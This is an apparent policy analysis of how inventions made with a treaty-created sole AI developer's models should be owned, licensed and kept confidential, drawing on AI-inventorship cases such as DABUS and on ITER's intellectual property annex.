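Under developer ownership, the manufacturer in state D could produce the drug only if the sole developer chose to license it. Governments would press the developer to favour their own companies, and it would in effect decide which countries could make each new drug, alloy or chip. That is a strong reason to reject developer ownership, even if it raised more money. The developer could license an essential medicine cheaply to its poorer members without bargaining with a firm, which is the best feature of this arrangement, but a narrow power to force a licence could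 achieve the same thing without taking every invention from the firm that made it.

### When there is no other supplier

Albergotti could expect drug companies to refuse a royalty partly because they can buy AI from another developer. Under the monopoly, a firm that refused would have to use a weaker permitted model or rely on its chemists. The royalty the sole developer could demand would depend on how much worse those alternatives were, and therefore on where the treaty set the training threshold.

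Ordinary contract terms also become more dangerous when there is only one developer. Anthropic can change its commercial terms with 30 days' notice, though not retroactively, and can end a customer's contract without cause with the same notice. A drug programme may last more than a decade, so a sole developer with these powers could wait until a firm depended on its model and then demand a royalty on all the firm's later discoveries. The treaty could prevent this by setting the ownership rule in its own text, or by guaranteeing each project the terms that applied when it began.

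There is still a fair argument for royalties, because forty states might pay for the models while most of the profitable inventions came from a few countries with large drug and technology industries. State A could tax the drug firm's profits, but the other thirty-nine mostly could not. A royalty paid to the organisation would give all forty some benefit.

A shared tax on profits could do the same with less harm to investment. In the example above, a 20% tax would reduce the firm's average gain from $50 million to $40 million if the firm could deduct all its losses from failed trials. The trials would still be worth running. Such a tax would be politically difficult because member states would have to agree to share the revenue, and most governments guard their power to tax closely.

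Royalties seem easiest to justify when firms can choose whether to pay them. The sole developer could offer free or subsidised computing power in return for a royalty, much as Altman suggested, as long as every firm could instead pay an ordinary usage price and owe no royalty. Without a limit on that price, the developer could set it so high that firms would, in practice, have to accept the royalty.

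### The risk that the developer learns from its users

Ownership would be of little use to the drug firm if the sole developer learned of the compound first and published it, because a patent requires an invention to be new. Two controversial announcements in September 2026 show how hard it can be to tell whether an AI company has benefited from its users' work.

#### The Navier–Stokes proof

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic spent almost a year on problems about the equations of fluid flow. They used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, dates their breakthrough to 15 August. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the closely related Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems that carried a million-dollar prize.

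Buckmaster had put all of the pair's drafts into Codex, and he asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on them or had access to them. By his account in Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, OpenAI staff replied that the model did not look up user data, but they did not answer a second question about training. Buckmaster did not claim to know whether OpenAI had used the drafts.

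OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) acknowledges that the company began work on 1 September after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems. It denies that OpenAI's researchers or AI agents saw any of the pair's work before that work was released, and says that the proofs differ significantly. The company thought it unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but could not rule it out.

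According to Scientific American, Buckmaster also alleged that OpenAI took on the problem after learning that the pair were using a specific method on a related one, and OpenAI denied all the allegations. A shared method would not prove copying. Quanta Magazine reported that both teams relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed.

The effect of the rumour is much clearer. OpenAI says the rumour helped to prompt the project, and the agents finished about 88 hours after the first one started. Willison compares this to computer security, where news that a flaw exists can be enough for someone else's AI agents to find it. A drug firm would have the same problem, because a rival that knew only which disease target had produced a promising result could set its own agents to work on that target.

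#### The CRISPR-like enzyme system

The other announcement was about an enzyme system with DNA repeats like those of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports that Claude found the system with only high-level direction from the company's scientists.

Hunt reported in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) that the claim was causing controversy by early October. Anthropic also sells Claude to life scientists elsewhere, who may be studying the same kind of DNA data. If one of them had shared a similar unpublished result with Claude, that scientist would want to know whether the result had contributed to the discovery.

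A similar result would not prove that a company had used its customers' work. Two teams that search the same DNA databases can find the same thing, and two teams that start from the same mathematical strategy can write similar proofs. The confidentiality clauses in both companies' business contracts also exempt information that the company develops independently. A customer who suspected that a company had used its work would have to prove it, and the company holds most of the evidence, including the training data and access records that could settle the question.

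### Confidentiality rules for a monopoly supplier

Today, a firm that distrusts its AI supplier can switch to another or stop using AI for its most sensitive work. Under the monopoly, it would have no other supplier to switch to, and stopping would mean giving up the best models. The sole developer would therefore need stricter confidentiality rules than today's suppliers do.

#### Training and safety monitoring

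Anthropic's commercial terms bar it from training on customers' content, and OpenAI's 2025 agreement allows this only with the customer's explicit consent. Individuals have less protection. OpenAI can train on their conversations unless they opt out, according to ConductAtlas' *AI model training data use*. ConductAtlas' *Intellectual Property and Output Ownership* reports a similar default for Claude's individual users. A professor or the founder of a small start-up may well have an individual account, so the sole developer should give everyone the same protection as businesses.

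The rule should also cover de-identified data. Removing a mathematician's name from a draft protects their privacy, but the developer could still use the proof. Consent would also mean little if the developer could refuse service to anyone who withheld it. The drawback is that the developer would have less access to records of what scientists tried and why it failed, which could make the models considerably better at science. The developer could offer to buy these records from users, who would be free to decline.

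A sole developer would have to look for people trying to design weapons or train forbidden models, so it could not promise never to read what users write. It could restrict this work to a separate security team that logged every conversation it opened and could not pass the contents to researchers or contractors. Member governments should not receive commercial information this way either, since a security report on the drug firm in state A could be very useful to an industry ministry in state D. State B, which hosts the data centre, would have to promise not to inspect the records for its own purposes.

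The same restrictions should apply to records of who uses the models and for what. The Navier–Stokes case suggests that knowing someone is close to an answer may be enough for a competitor. A sudden increase in a drug firm's questions about one protein could reveal as much as the name of the compound.

#### Competing with users

R&D World reported that Anthropic would start its own drug discovery programme for neglected diseases while selling research software to drug companies. If a sole developer did this, its customers would have to describe their plans to a competitor. Banning such programmes would avoid the conflict, but it would also keep the developer from working on neglected diseases, where a public organisation could do the most good because private firms expect little profit. The developer could instead run its programme through a separate body with the same access to the models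 as any outside firm and no access to users' records.

#### Proof and compensation

If the sole developer or a contractor announced a result very close to one that a user had already submitted in confidence, the treaty could require the developer to show that it had reached the result independently. An independent custodian could keep time-stamped digital fingerprints of users' submissions and of the training data, which would make tampering detectable without revealing the contents. The developer would need to preserve the files themselves in encrypted form. This requirement to prove independence should apply only to specific, unpublished results. Otherwise a company could submit thousands of guesses and claim a share in whatever the developer later discovered.

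The treaty should also provide that submitting an idea to the model does not count as publishing it. Confidential disclosure does not normally prevent a patent, but firms should not have to litigate that point in forty countries.

Compensation for a breach of confidence would need to be much higher than current contracts allow. Anthropic's commercial terms exclude lost profits and generally limit damages to the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. OpenAI's 2025 agreement allows claims for indirect losses after a breach of confidence but normally has a similar overall limit, unless OpenAI was grossly negligent or acted deliberately. A small drug firm that pays $100,000 a year for access might lose a compound worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

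## Inventions with no human inventor

Strict confidentiality would protect the drug firm's compound only until the firm was ready to patent it. The firm would then have to name an inventor, and it might not have one. The chemists described a disease target, but the model suggested the molecule. Nearly every court and patent office that has considered the question accepts only humans as inventors. If the chemists don't qualify, nobody can own a patent on the compound, regardless of the firm's contract with the sole developer.

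### Why a patent needs an inventor

Patent law generally gives an invention to the person who made it and requires every later owner to derive their rights from that person. In Britain, a patent can go to the inventor, to someone already entitled to the invention when it was made, such as an employer, or to someone who acquired the right from one of them. The UK Supreme Court held in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023) that no one else can be granted a patent. So if no human made an invention, an AI company that signs over its rights in a model's answers transfers no right to patent it.

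American courts identify the inventor by asking who conceived the invention. The United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) sets out the test in *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025). Conception means forming in one's mind a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention", clear enough that somebody with ordinary skill could carry it out without extensive research. A general goal or research plan is not enough. A chemist who wants a drug that blocks a certain protein does not have the kind of idea the test requires until they can draw the molecule and explain how to make it, and even then they may have got the idea from someone or something else.

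### The DABUS cases

Stephen Thaler, an American technologist, built an AI system called DABUS. In 2018 he began applying for patents on two things he said it had invented, a food container with a fractal wall and a flashing emergency beacon. According to Thaler, DABUS had received only general training, conceived both inventions by itself and recognised that they were new. He claimed the right to the patents because he owned DABUS.

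In the United States, the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, ruled in 2022 that the text of the Patent Act requires a human inventor (Foley & Lardner, 2022). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2023 (Managing IP, *SCOTUS rejects plea to review DABUS decision*). It also declined to hear Thaler's copyright appeal over a work he credited to his AI software (Holland & Knight, 2026).

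The UK Supreme Court also rejected Thaler's claim to own whatever his machine invented. He had relied on a doctrine about physical property, under which the owner of a cow also owns its calf, but the court said that an invention is not a physical thing. Thaler then named himself as the inventor on a related application, but attached a statement that DABUS had conceived the invention. The High Court of England and Wales, in *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2025), found this "obviously defective". The judge accepted that an applicant who had not mentioned the AI would have faced no objection. IPKat's *No take-backs for Thaler on AI inventorship claim* (2025) called Thaler a victim of his own honesty. In November 2025 the High Court refused him permission to appeal, although he could still ask the Court of Appeal.

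The German Federal Court of Justice was more accommodating. In *DABUS* (2024), it agreed that a machine cannot be an inventor but allowed Thaler to name himself as the inventor, with a note that he had prompted DABUS to generate the invention. It held that a person qualifies by significantly influencing the overall result, even if that contribution is not inventive in itself. The Swiss Federal Administrative Court's *Artificial Intelligence is not an inventor* (2025) reports a similar result. According to Lenz & Staehelin's *AI Cannot Be an Inventor*, Thaler qualified there because he had trained DABUS, supplied data and recognised its output as an invention.

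Japan was stricter. Its Intellectual Property High Court (2025) ruled that the right to a patent arises only when a human makes an invention. It also rejected Thaler's argument that TRIPS, the trade agreement on intellectual property, obliges Japan to protect inventions that AI makes autonomously. The Supreme Court dismissed his final appeal on 4 March 2026, as the Japanese foundation SOFTIC reported.

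South Africa granted Thaler a patent in 2021. Its patent office does not examine claims about who the inventor was in international applications like his, as IPKat points out, though the press greeted the patent as a breakthrough. An Australian judge did rule that a machine could be an inventor, but a higher court soon overturned that decision.

None of these cases settled how much a person must contribute. The British courts took Thaler's account as true without investigating what DABUS had done. Lord Kitchin of the UK Supreme Court said that the outcome might well have been different if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and called DABUS a highly sophisticated tool. Unlike Thaler, most companies will name a person, such as a chemist, as the inventor, and any dispute will be about whether that person contributed enough.

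### How much a person must contribute

The USPTO has already changed its approach once. In February 2024 it adopted the Pannu factors, a test American courts use to decide whether people invented something jointly. Each person must contribute significantly to the invention and do more than explain what was already known. Under that guidance, a scientist who contributed enough could be the inventor even if a model supplied the rest.

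In November 2025 the USPTO withdrew this guidance. It reasoned that a model is not a person, so a scientist who works only with a model has no co-inventor, and a test for co-inventors doesn't apply. The office now compares AI to laboratory equipment, software and research databases. It asks only whether the scientist conceived the invention in the ordinary sense.

Rich and Borella (2025) argue that the law has not changed and that the office is telling its examiners to be more flexible. But the new approach could be harder on inventors in court than the old one, because a sole inventor must have conceived the whole invention, while a co-inventor needs to contribute only part of it. If a model supplied half the idea, calling the model a tool does not explain how the scientist conceived that half.

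The European Patent Office (EPO) refused Thaler's applications, and its Legal Board of Appeal confirmed in December 2021 that only a human can be an inventor. But the office does not check whether the person named on an application was the inventor. China's revised patent examination guidelines, in force since January 2026, also require a human inventor who made a creative contribution to the substance of the invention (translated in China IP Law Update, *China's National Intellectual Property Administration Releases Revised Guidelines for Patent Examination*, 2025). Chinese examiners normally take the applicant's word unless they have evidence against it.

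China also distinguishes inventions that people make with AI from those that AI generates without a substantial human contribution. DLA Piper (2025) infers that the latter cannot be patented. The Chinese test looks stricter than the German one because it requires creativity, not just influence. According to ip fray's *China's top court reinforces human-inventor rule*, future lawsuits are likely to test how much creativity is enough.

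### From checking an idea to finding one nobody asked for

The table applies the American and German tests to five ways of finding a drug. The entries are predictions, because the DABUS courts did not have to decide cases like these.

| What happened | Patent in the United States | Patent in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| A chemist designed a compound and asked the model to check it for toxicity | Secure | Secure |
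| A chemist gave the model a core structure and exact limits, then chose among the variants it produced | Probably secure | Secure |
| A chemist named a disease target, and the model proposed the compound | Doubtful | Probably secure |
| A manager asked for new heart drugs, and agents chose the target, then designed and tested the compound | Probably fails | Unsettled |
| Agents working on something else found a compound that nobody had asked for | Almost certainly fails | Unsettled |

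The drug firm in state A is in the third row. Its chemists understood the compound once they read the model's answer, and the USPTO's comparison of AI with laboratory equipment might help them claim to be the inventors. But if a colleague had given them the same answer, the colleague would have been the inventor. American courts have sometimes held that, in unpredictable fields, nobody has conceived an invention until an experiment works. The firm could argue that conception therefore happened in its laboratory. That argument, and possibly the firm's patent, would get weaker as models got better at predicting which molecules work.

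Detailed instructions to a model would help support a person's claim to be the inventor. The law firm Nixon Peabody suggests keeping prompts as evidence, according to 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. A scientist could give detailed instructions by supplying a model with genetic data from patients with a particular cancer and telling it to find genes that meet stated conditions. A scientist who only asked a model to search all available cancer data for possible treatments would have to show creative selection or testing afterwards.

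The German court left open whether someone can be the inventor by starting an AI system's search for a solution, or by building or owning the system. The patent attorney Malte Köllner went a little further, telling JUVE Patent that anyone who gives an AI system a suitable problem can be the inventor of its solution. The court also assumed in 2024 that no system looks for inventions without any human preparation or influence. That assumption is harder to make now that agents work in large teams for days.

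Under a generous test, training a model could make someone an inventor, as it helped to do for Thaler in Switzerland. The contractor's engineers in state C might then claim a share in every drug that the model suggested to the sole developer's customers. The treaty would need to require the engineers to give up such claims.

#### The developer would hold the evidence

Because patent offices rarely check who the inventor was, challenges would usually come years later. The manufacturer in state D might copy the drug, wait for the firm to sue, and then argue that the patent was invalid because no human had conceived the compound. The best evidence would be the record of the chemists' prompts and the model's answers, which the sole developer would hold. The developer could then threaten the patents of any firm that had used its models. An independent custodian should keep these records and release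 them only under a court order.

A mistake about inventorship can invalidate a patent. In April 2026 the Federal Circuit struck down patents on outdoor railings because the owner, Fortress Iron, had left out a Chinese inventor and could not correct the error, according to Bloomberg Law's *Inventorship Issue Dooms Railing Patents at Federal Circuit* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Who Invented That?* (2026) tells patent owners to keep the ruling in mind when they use AI. Nixon Peabody warns that one claim without a human inventor could invalidate a whole patent, including claims to which people contributed. This is possible but untested, since the missing inventor in the Fortress Iron case was a person.

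Even a modest risk could discourage investment. Atamewan (2026), in *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build*, argues that buyers and investors should price doubt about who invented something as a separate risk. In the earlier example, a firm that paid no royalty gained $50 million on average from running its drug trials. A 20% chance that a court would cancel the patent and leave the firm with no profit from a successful drug would reduce that average gain to zero.

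### What protects an invention without a patent

A firm could keep the invention secret. Trade secret law has no inventor requirement, so it protects a valuable process whether a person or a model devised it. Secrecy would suit a catalyst that never leaves the factory, but not a drug on public sale.

A secret may also be less durable under a monopoly, because competitors would have access to the same model. American law does not protect information that others can readily work out by proper means, and asking the model a fairly obvious question might count. The protection of a firm's secret would then depend on how unusual its question was. Nixon Peabody also warns that entering information into public AI tools can damage secrecy. Akopyan (2026), in *AI Does Not Destroy Patent Rights*, attributes such losses mostly to poor channels and poor judgment rather than to AI itself, which is another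 reason for the sole developer to promise confidentiality to everyone.

Drug companies have an additional form of protection: for some years after approving a new drug, regulators do not let competitors rely on the original company's trial data. In the United States this generally lasts five years for a conventional drug and twelve for a biological one, such as an antibody. It rewards whoever paid for the trials, and nobody has to prove who invented the drug. However, it does not stop a rival from running its own trials, and new alloys and computer chips have no similar protection.

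Without a patent, a secret or protected data, the invention is in the public domain and anyone may use it. This may be the best outcome for software that costs little to finish, since many firms could improve it and compete on price. But it could mean that nobody develops a drug that still needs $200 million of trials.

### What a treaty could do with these inventions

Member states could agree on a new rule. Japan's Intellectual Property High Court said that legislators should decide whether to protect AI inventions, and whether any protection should match that of an ordinary patent. After a consultation in 2022, the British government decided not to change its law. According to Pinsent Masons' *High Court rejects new bid over Thaler's AI invention patent*, one of the firm's patent lawyers thinks any change will need international alignment. A treaty among forty states could provide some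 alignment, but it would not bind patent offices elsewhere. The states would have four main options.

#### Leave them free to all

The argument for this rule is that patents exist to encourage people to invent things they otherwise would not. Agents that find a useful compound while doing other work need no encouragement, and the discovery costs almost nothing, so a patent would raise the compound's price without producing more inventions.

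A rule that lets anyone freely use inventions with no human inventor has a weakness, because developing an invention can need encouragement too. With a drug, most of the money is spent after the discovery. Firms would also have a strong reason to exaggerate their chemists' role or keep the invention secret, and either would deny the public free use. The rule makes most sense for inventions that are cheap to develop and hard to hide.

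#### Give them to the sole developer

The developer has a respectable case for owning an invention that no user conceived, because the member states paid for the model that produced it and no user has a better claim. As a public body, the developer could also license the invention to every member on equal terms and withhold it if it was dangerous.

The main objection is that the developer would benefit whenever people contributed less to an invention. It could set its own agents to work on a disease before any drug firm asked about it. It could also argue that its customers' inventions had no human inventor, using the records of their conversations as evidence. The member states could reduce this temptation by sending the income to a separate fund, but the developer would still decide who could make each product.

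#### Give them to whoever directed the run

The patent could go to the person or firm that chooses the problem, pays for the computing time and decides what to do with the answer. There is usually such a person or firm, and it is likely to be best placed to develop the invention. It will invest more if it has an exclusive right, and it would no longer need to falsely name its chemists as the inventors of a molecule that an AI designed. Britain adopted a similar rule in 1988, when it gave the copyright in computer-generated works to the person who makes the arrangements for creating them.

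This rule would reward people for buying computing time. A Japanese government committee warned in 2016 that treating AI-created works like human ones could let those with access to AI monopolise vast amounts of information and knowledge, a warning the court quoted in the DABUS case. The rule is also unclear when agents produce a compound that the person who started them wasn't looking for.

#### Create a shorter special right

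A patent lasts twenty years however long the invention took. If AI makes discovery cheap but leaves testing expensive, protection should depend on the testing. Member states could create a right for firms that commit to developing an invention. The right could begin when the product goes on sale, last perhaps seven years, and lapse if the firm abandons the work.

A firm would prefer twenty years of protection to seven, so it would still claim that a human had invented the compound. Courts would have to decide when a person who used AI counts as the inventor, which the DABUS cases left unclear. The states could avoid this by applying the shorter right to everything invented with the sole developer's models, except that TRIPS requires at least twenty years for ordinary patents, so they could not simply shorten protection for inventions that people conceived.

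A right tied to development nevertheless seems the best choice for drugs, because it rewards the work that remains expensive even with AI. It could build on the data protection that drug regulators already administer, and it would not depend on who had the idea. Most other inventions without a human inventor could be free to use. The states would have to identify in advance the few other products, such as new aircraft materials, that need long and costly testing before anyone can sell them.

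### Claiming or publishing a whole field first

The sole developer would have the best models, including unreleased ones, and most of the computing power. It could use its agents to search for every promising molecule against thousands of diseases, then patent or publish them all before any drug firm started work.

The human-inventor rule currently hinders mass patenting, though an applicant can get round it by naming an employee whom nobody questions. Other obstacles are shrinking. Current and former in-house lawyers from Google and Meta said that experienced attorneys often preferred AI-drafted patent applications to human ones in blind tests, according to Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents*. A treaty that gave AI inventions to the developer, or to whoever directed the run, would remove the human-inventor obstacle too, and would need to put another limit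 in its place, such as a requirement for laboratory results or fees that rose steeply with the number of applications.

Mass publication could do as much harm, though it sounds more generous. Once somebody publishes enough for a skilled chemist to make a molecule, it is no longer new and so generally can't be patented, even if nobody has tested it as a medicine. A firm could still try to patent a particular medical use, but that often gives weaker protection than a patent on the molecule. If the developer published ten million plausible compounds, it might make thousands of useful drugs unprofitable to test.

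The model could even block patents on unpublished compounds. Whether an invention is obvious depends on what skilled people in the field could do, and under the monopoly they would all have access to the same model. An examiner could give the model the firm's problem and, if it produced the same compound, might refuse the patent as obvious. The German court left open how the use of AI affects the test for obviousness.

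The treaty could bar the developer from seeking patents in the fields where its customers work. For drugs, it could also require the developer to keep untested compounds confidential for a fixed period, offer them to any firm willing to run trials, and then publish those that no firm wanted. Members might agree to ignore mass publications of untested compounds when judging whether an invention is new. Patent offices outside the treaty would still count them, and a drug firm that could not patent a compound in the United States or China for this reason might not run the trials.

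## How ITER's members share rights with one another

Rules about who owns an invention don't settle what an owner in one member state owes to firms in the others. The ITER treaty has one of the fullest sets of rules on this of any treaty. ITER is an experimental fusion reactor that China, the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building in southern France. The members provide about 90% of the machine as finished parts, according to ITER (2026), so companies working for seven members have been inventing things for the same project.

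ITER's members signed the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (US Department of Energy copy) in 2006. Its Annex on Information and Intellectual Property sets out who owns each invention and what the owner must license to the other members. Those members' rights are strongest for public fusion research and weakest for uses unrelated to fusion.

### Who owns an invention

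Clause 4.1.1 lets whoever creates an invention own it in every country. The owner might be a government, a company under contract, or the domestic agency through which a member supplies its parts. National law determines how a government and its own companies divide the rights. But every member must write matching terms into its contracts, so that a supplier cannot sell its government a part and then refuse licences to the other six.

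Under clauses 5.1.1 and 6.1, however, the ITER Organization owns whatever its central staff invent, including staff on loan from a member, and any royalties go into its budget. ITER's ownership rules therefore fall between Forethought's draft treaty, which would give the organisation everything, and Intelsat's Article 17, which normally left inventions with contractors.

If a sole developer copied ITER's rules, ownership of an invention would depend on who employed the engineers who made it. If a laboratory's researchers moved onto the organisation's payroll, the organisation would own what they invented from then on, even if they still worked in the same place. Each laboratory would therefore have a good reason to keep its best people as contractors.

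Clause 7.4 makes joint inventors co-owners if they cannot protect their parts separately. They must then agree on how to divide and use their rights, and the annex has no default rule if they fail to agree. The lack of a default probably does little harm at ITER, where one team can patent a magnet and another its power supply. But if engineers from three laboratories trained a model together, nobody could tell which weights came from whom. Co-ownership would become the normal case, and joint control is difficult, so a treaty for AI would do better to give jointly trained weights to the organisation.

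### What owners must license

An owner's duties depend on the field of use, meaning what someone else wants the invention for. Suppose a Korean company invents a better magnet joint under an ITER contract. A Japanese university could use it in a government fusion programme without paying, and nobody could withdraw that permission, even if South Korea left ITER (clause 4.1.2).

If a Japanese company wanted to use the joint in a power plant, Japan could ask for a non-exclusive licence and pass it on to the company for use in Japan (4.1.3). The terms would have to be at least as good as anybody else's. If a Korean firm paid a 3% royalty, for example, the owner could not charge the Japanese company 5%. But if the company wanted the joint for a hospital scanner, the annex would only encourage the owner to make a deal (4.1.4).

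The rule on commercial fusion makes it harder for an owner to favour its own country's industry. Members must keep records of their licences and share them with one another, so Japan could check what the Korean firm paid. But the rule does not limit the price, so an owner that charged everybody 30% would comply. An owner that made all the joints itself would still have to offer a licence, but there would be no earlier licence to compare the terms with. ITER has had little need to resolve this because nobody sells fusion power yet.

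The licences for inventions that the ITER Organization owns are worded differently. The free licence covers "fusion research and development" (5.1.2), whether or not the research is publicly funded. The other covers "commercial use" (5.1.3) without limiting it to fusion, so read literally it would include use in hospital scanners. The drafters may not have intended this, since ITER's *Intellectual property* describes the same three fields for everyone's inventions. A sole developer's inventions could be useful in every industry, so omitting such a limit would greatly widen the licence.

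All members receive these licences on equal terms, although Euratom contributes five elevenths of the construction and each of the others one eleventh. Equal terms are easier to accept when even the smallest share is 9%. If forty states paid for a sole developer, some would contribute a small fraction of 1%, and the largest contributors would probably want something extra in return.

### Older technology and trade secrets

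Many parts also contain a supplier's older technology. The supplier keeps this background IP, and the other members have weaker rights to it. If the reactor needs an older patent, the members and the organisation receive a free licence for public fusion research (4.2.2). For commercial fusion, the supplier's government only has to use its "best efforts" to make the component available on reasonable terms or arrange a licence (4.2.5). A government that seriously tried to persuade its supplier and failed would probably have met this obligation.

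Trade secrets have more protection. The ITER Organization may use a supplier's secret method for free, but only to build, run, maintain and repair the reactor (4.2.3). It must keep the method confidential and pay compensation for any misuse. Another member that wants the method for its own public research has to pay for a licence or buy the finished part. Again, the supplier's government promises only to try its best to arrange this (4.2.4).

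| Property | Owner | Public fusion research | Commercial fusion | Other uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New inventions by members and their suppliers | Whoever made them | Free, irrevocable licence | Non-exclusive licence, on terms no less favourable than others receive | Encouragement only |
| New inventions by ITER's own staff | The ITER Organization | Free, irrevocable licence, which also covers private research | Same as above | Same as commercial fusion, on a literal reading |
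| Joint work that the makers cannot separate | The makers together, on terms they agree | Presumably as for other new inventions | Presumably the same | Presumably the same |
| Older patents and other non-secret technology that the reactor needs | The original owner | Free, irrevocable licence | Best efforts | Encouragement only |
| Older trade secrets that the reactor needs | The original owner | Free for ITER's own reactor; best efforts to offer members a paid licence or the part | Best efforts | Encouragement only |
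| New inventions licensed to firms outside the membership | No change | Only under rules that all members approve | Only under rules that all members approve | Only under rules that all members approve |

The unanimity rule in the last row (clauses 4.3 and 5.3) gives every member a veto over the conditions for outsiders. Article 20 of the main treaty also means that no member has to transfer technology if its export-control laws forbid it. A similar exception would be hard to avoid in a treaty on AI, but it could undo much of the duty to share, because governments would be most likely to control the export of the methods that other members most wanted.

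### Declaring old and new technology

These rules work only if people can tell old technology from new. ITER therefore asks suppliers to declare their background IP during contracting. ITER's *Declaration of Background Intellectual Property* has spaces for patents, copyright, software, trademarks and trade secrets, and for any licences the supplier has already granted. Signing the form does not transfer any property, but ITER's access rights depend on what the supplier enters.

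Grammatico (2013) explained in *Intellectual Property in the ITER Legal Framework* that suppliers to the domestic agencies must make the declaration before they win the contract, and can change it later only if ITER accepts their reasons. They therefore cannot begin work and then announce that their reports contain trade secrets. At the end of the contract, Fusion for Energy, the European domestic agency, compares the declaration with a second list of what the supplier created, according to its *Guide to filling in the background declaration*. The agency's model contract also requires a supplier that sells its background technology to pass its obligations on to the buyer.

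An early deadline would suit the sole developer too. A laboratory that had listed its methods before starting could not easily claim later that a valuable new technique predated the project. OpenAI would have to list Microsoft's rights before it joined. But a fairly complete list would be harder for an AI laboratory to make than for a magnet maker listing its patents, because much of the laboratory's advantage may lie in thousands of small decisions about data and training that nobody has written down. ITER's definition covers only documented know-how, so a laboratory could keep its most useful knowledge out of the scheme by not recording it.

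### What suppliers wanted

In 2011, ITER created a board to supervise intellectual property. Arnoux (2011) reported in *Safeguarding ITER inventions* that the board's chair, David Campbell, thought new inventions were fairly clear-cut and background technology was more delicate. The project would need suppliers' technology for years to maintain the parts they supplied, so it had to earn their trust.

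In Europe, Fusion for Energy agreed in October 2013 to bear more of the financial risk and offer businesses better intellectual property terms, according to Research Professional News' *Revamped finance plan to lure businesses to Iter* (2013). Sáez (2013), who worked for the agency, wrote that a contractor's inventions could belong to the contractor, the agency or both. A contractor that owned its inventions would have exclusive rights outside fusion and non-exclusive rights within it. Fusion for Energy's *Implementation of the Industrial Policy* says the agency developed its measures closely with industry and expected more companies to take part in return.

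Some suppliers did find other markets. Casteraz (2022) listed Pro-beam, whose work welding ITER's vacuum vessel helped it win a contract with the rocket maker ArianeGroup, and VAC-TRON, which began selling electrical connectors to the oil and gas industry. These are the agency's own success stories, and the companies might have entered those markets anyway.

The sole developer could not make quite the same offer, because most uses of a general-purpose model lie outside AI development. It could still let contractors keep the rights to uses outside that field for more ordinary inventions, such as a better cooling system for data centres.

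### Little evidence of licensing

ITER has put a lot of work into recording inventions, but there is much less evidence that members license them to one another. *The framework for sharing ITER intellectual property* (Takano, 2016) explains that a central database holds the declarations and licences, and that specialists from the domestic agencies have met every year since 2009 to discuss how to share the property.

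One invention in the database is a clamping jig that Hyun-Kook Shin developed at the Korean domestic agency. It lets one person assemble a part of an electrical converter, a job that previously took three people. ITER reported that the other members could obtain the rights, which in nearly every case means a free licence, but did not mention any member that had taken one. The database had only 33 records at the time, more than ten years after the members signed the treaty, although the machine has hundreds of thousands of first-of-a-kind components.

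The count may be low because suppliers invented little they thought worth protecting, or because they didn't report what they invented. ITER's *Tech Transfer* (2025) described the organisation's technology transfer programme as still under development that April. ITER's public accounts mostly count declarations and shared documents, and contain little about licences or royalties. The promise of terms no less favourable than others receive has therefore had almost no commercial test, and it would be risky to treat it as a proven way to keep an AI developer's prices fair.

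### Private fusion companies

The annex divides fusion into public research and commercial use. The members wrote it when there was almost no private fusion industry, as ITER acknowledged after a workshop in May 2024. By then investors had put billions of dollars into fusion companies, more than thirty of which attended. These companies were doing research with private money, so they fitted neither category well.

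The companies wanted to avoid repeating tests that ITER had already paid for. David Kingham of the British company Tokamak Energy said it had been "challenging to get a hold of information from ITER". This was partly because many of the project's documents, which probably number more than a million, contain background IP that belongs to others, so ITER has to check them before releasing them.

ITER launched a programme for private companies in November 2024, eighteen years after the members signed the treaty. *Private Sector Fusion Engagement Project* reports that ITER had shared more than 10,000 documents by April 2026, roughly 1% of the estimated total. Companies must be based in a member country and sign a user agreement, and ITER screens each request for export controls and other owners' rights. It has signed a fuller cooperation agreement with only one private firm, TAE Technologies.

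Ownership affected how quickly ITER could share its software. It could release programs under open-source licences straight away if it owned all the rights, or if the older technology inside them was already public. It needed the other owners' agreement to release the rest, and it completed the release in late 2025. A sole developer could face the same delay in publishing a safety tool that contained a contractor's code.

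Access to ITER's information also depends on national channels. Oak Ridge National Laboratory handles requests in the United States. Its *Accessing ITER Information* says that it gives information only to American entities and only from the American part of the project, and that it refers requests for background IP to the owners of that IP. Fusion Energy Insights' *3 Key Insights* reports that Alain Bécoulet of ITER told a 2026 workshop that a company that wants access should have a member nominate it. Britain is not a member, and Science|Business reported that wholly British companies would not receive all of ITER's knowledge.

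A slow start did limited damage at ITER because it does not expect to run its reactor on deuterium and tritium, the fuel for its main experiments, until 2039. Application firms could not wait nearly as long for access to an AI model. The AI developer's treaty would need to give private companies a direct route to access from the first day, and it should not let a government keep a firm out by declining to nominate it.

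### The drug example under ITER's rules

The annex would probably not cover the drug compound, because it deals with property that members, their suppliers and the ITER Organization generate while carrying out the treaty, whereas the drug firm in state A is a customer of the project. Similarly, a company that designed an electric motor in a workshop powered by fusion would owe ITER's members nothing. The manufacturer in state D would then have no right to a licence, and state B would gain no share of the compound by hosting the data centre.

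Member states could decide that using the models counts as carrying out the treaty. The firm would then own the compound, but its duties would depend on how the states defined the field. If they defined it as AI, medicine would be an "other use" and the firm could refuse the manufacturer a licence. If the field included everything people do with the models, state D could demand a licence for its manufacturer on the best terms anyone received.

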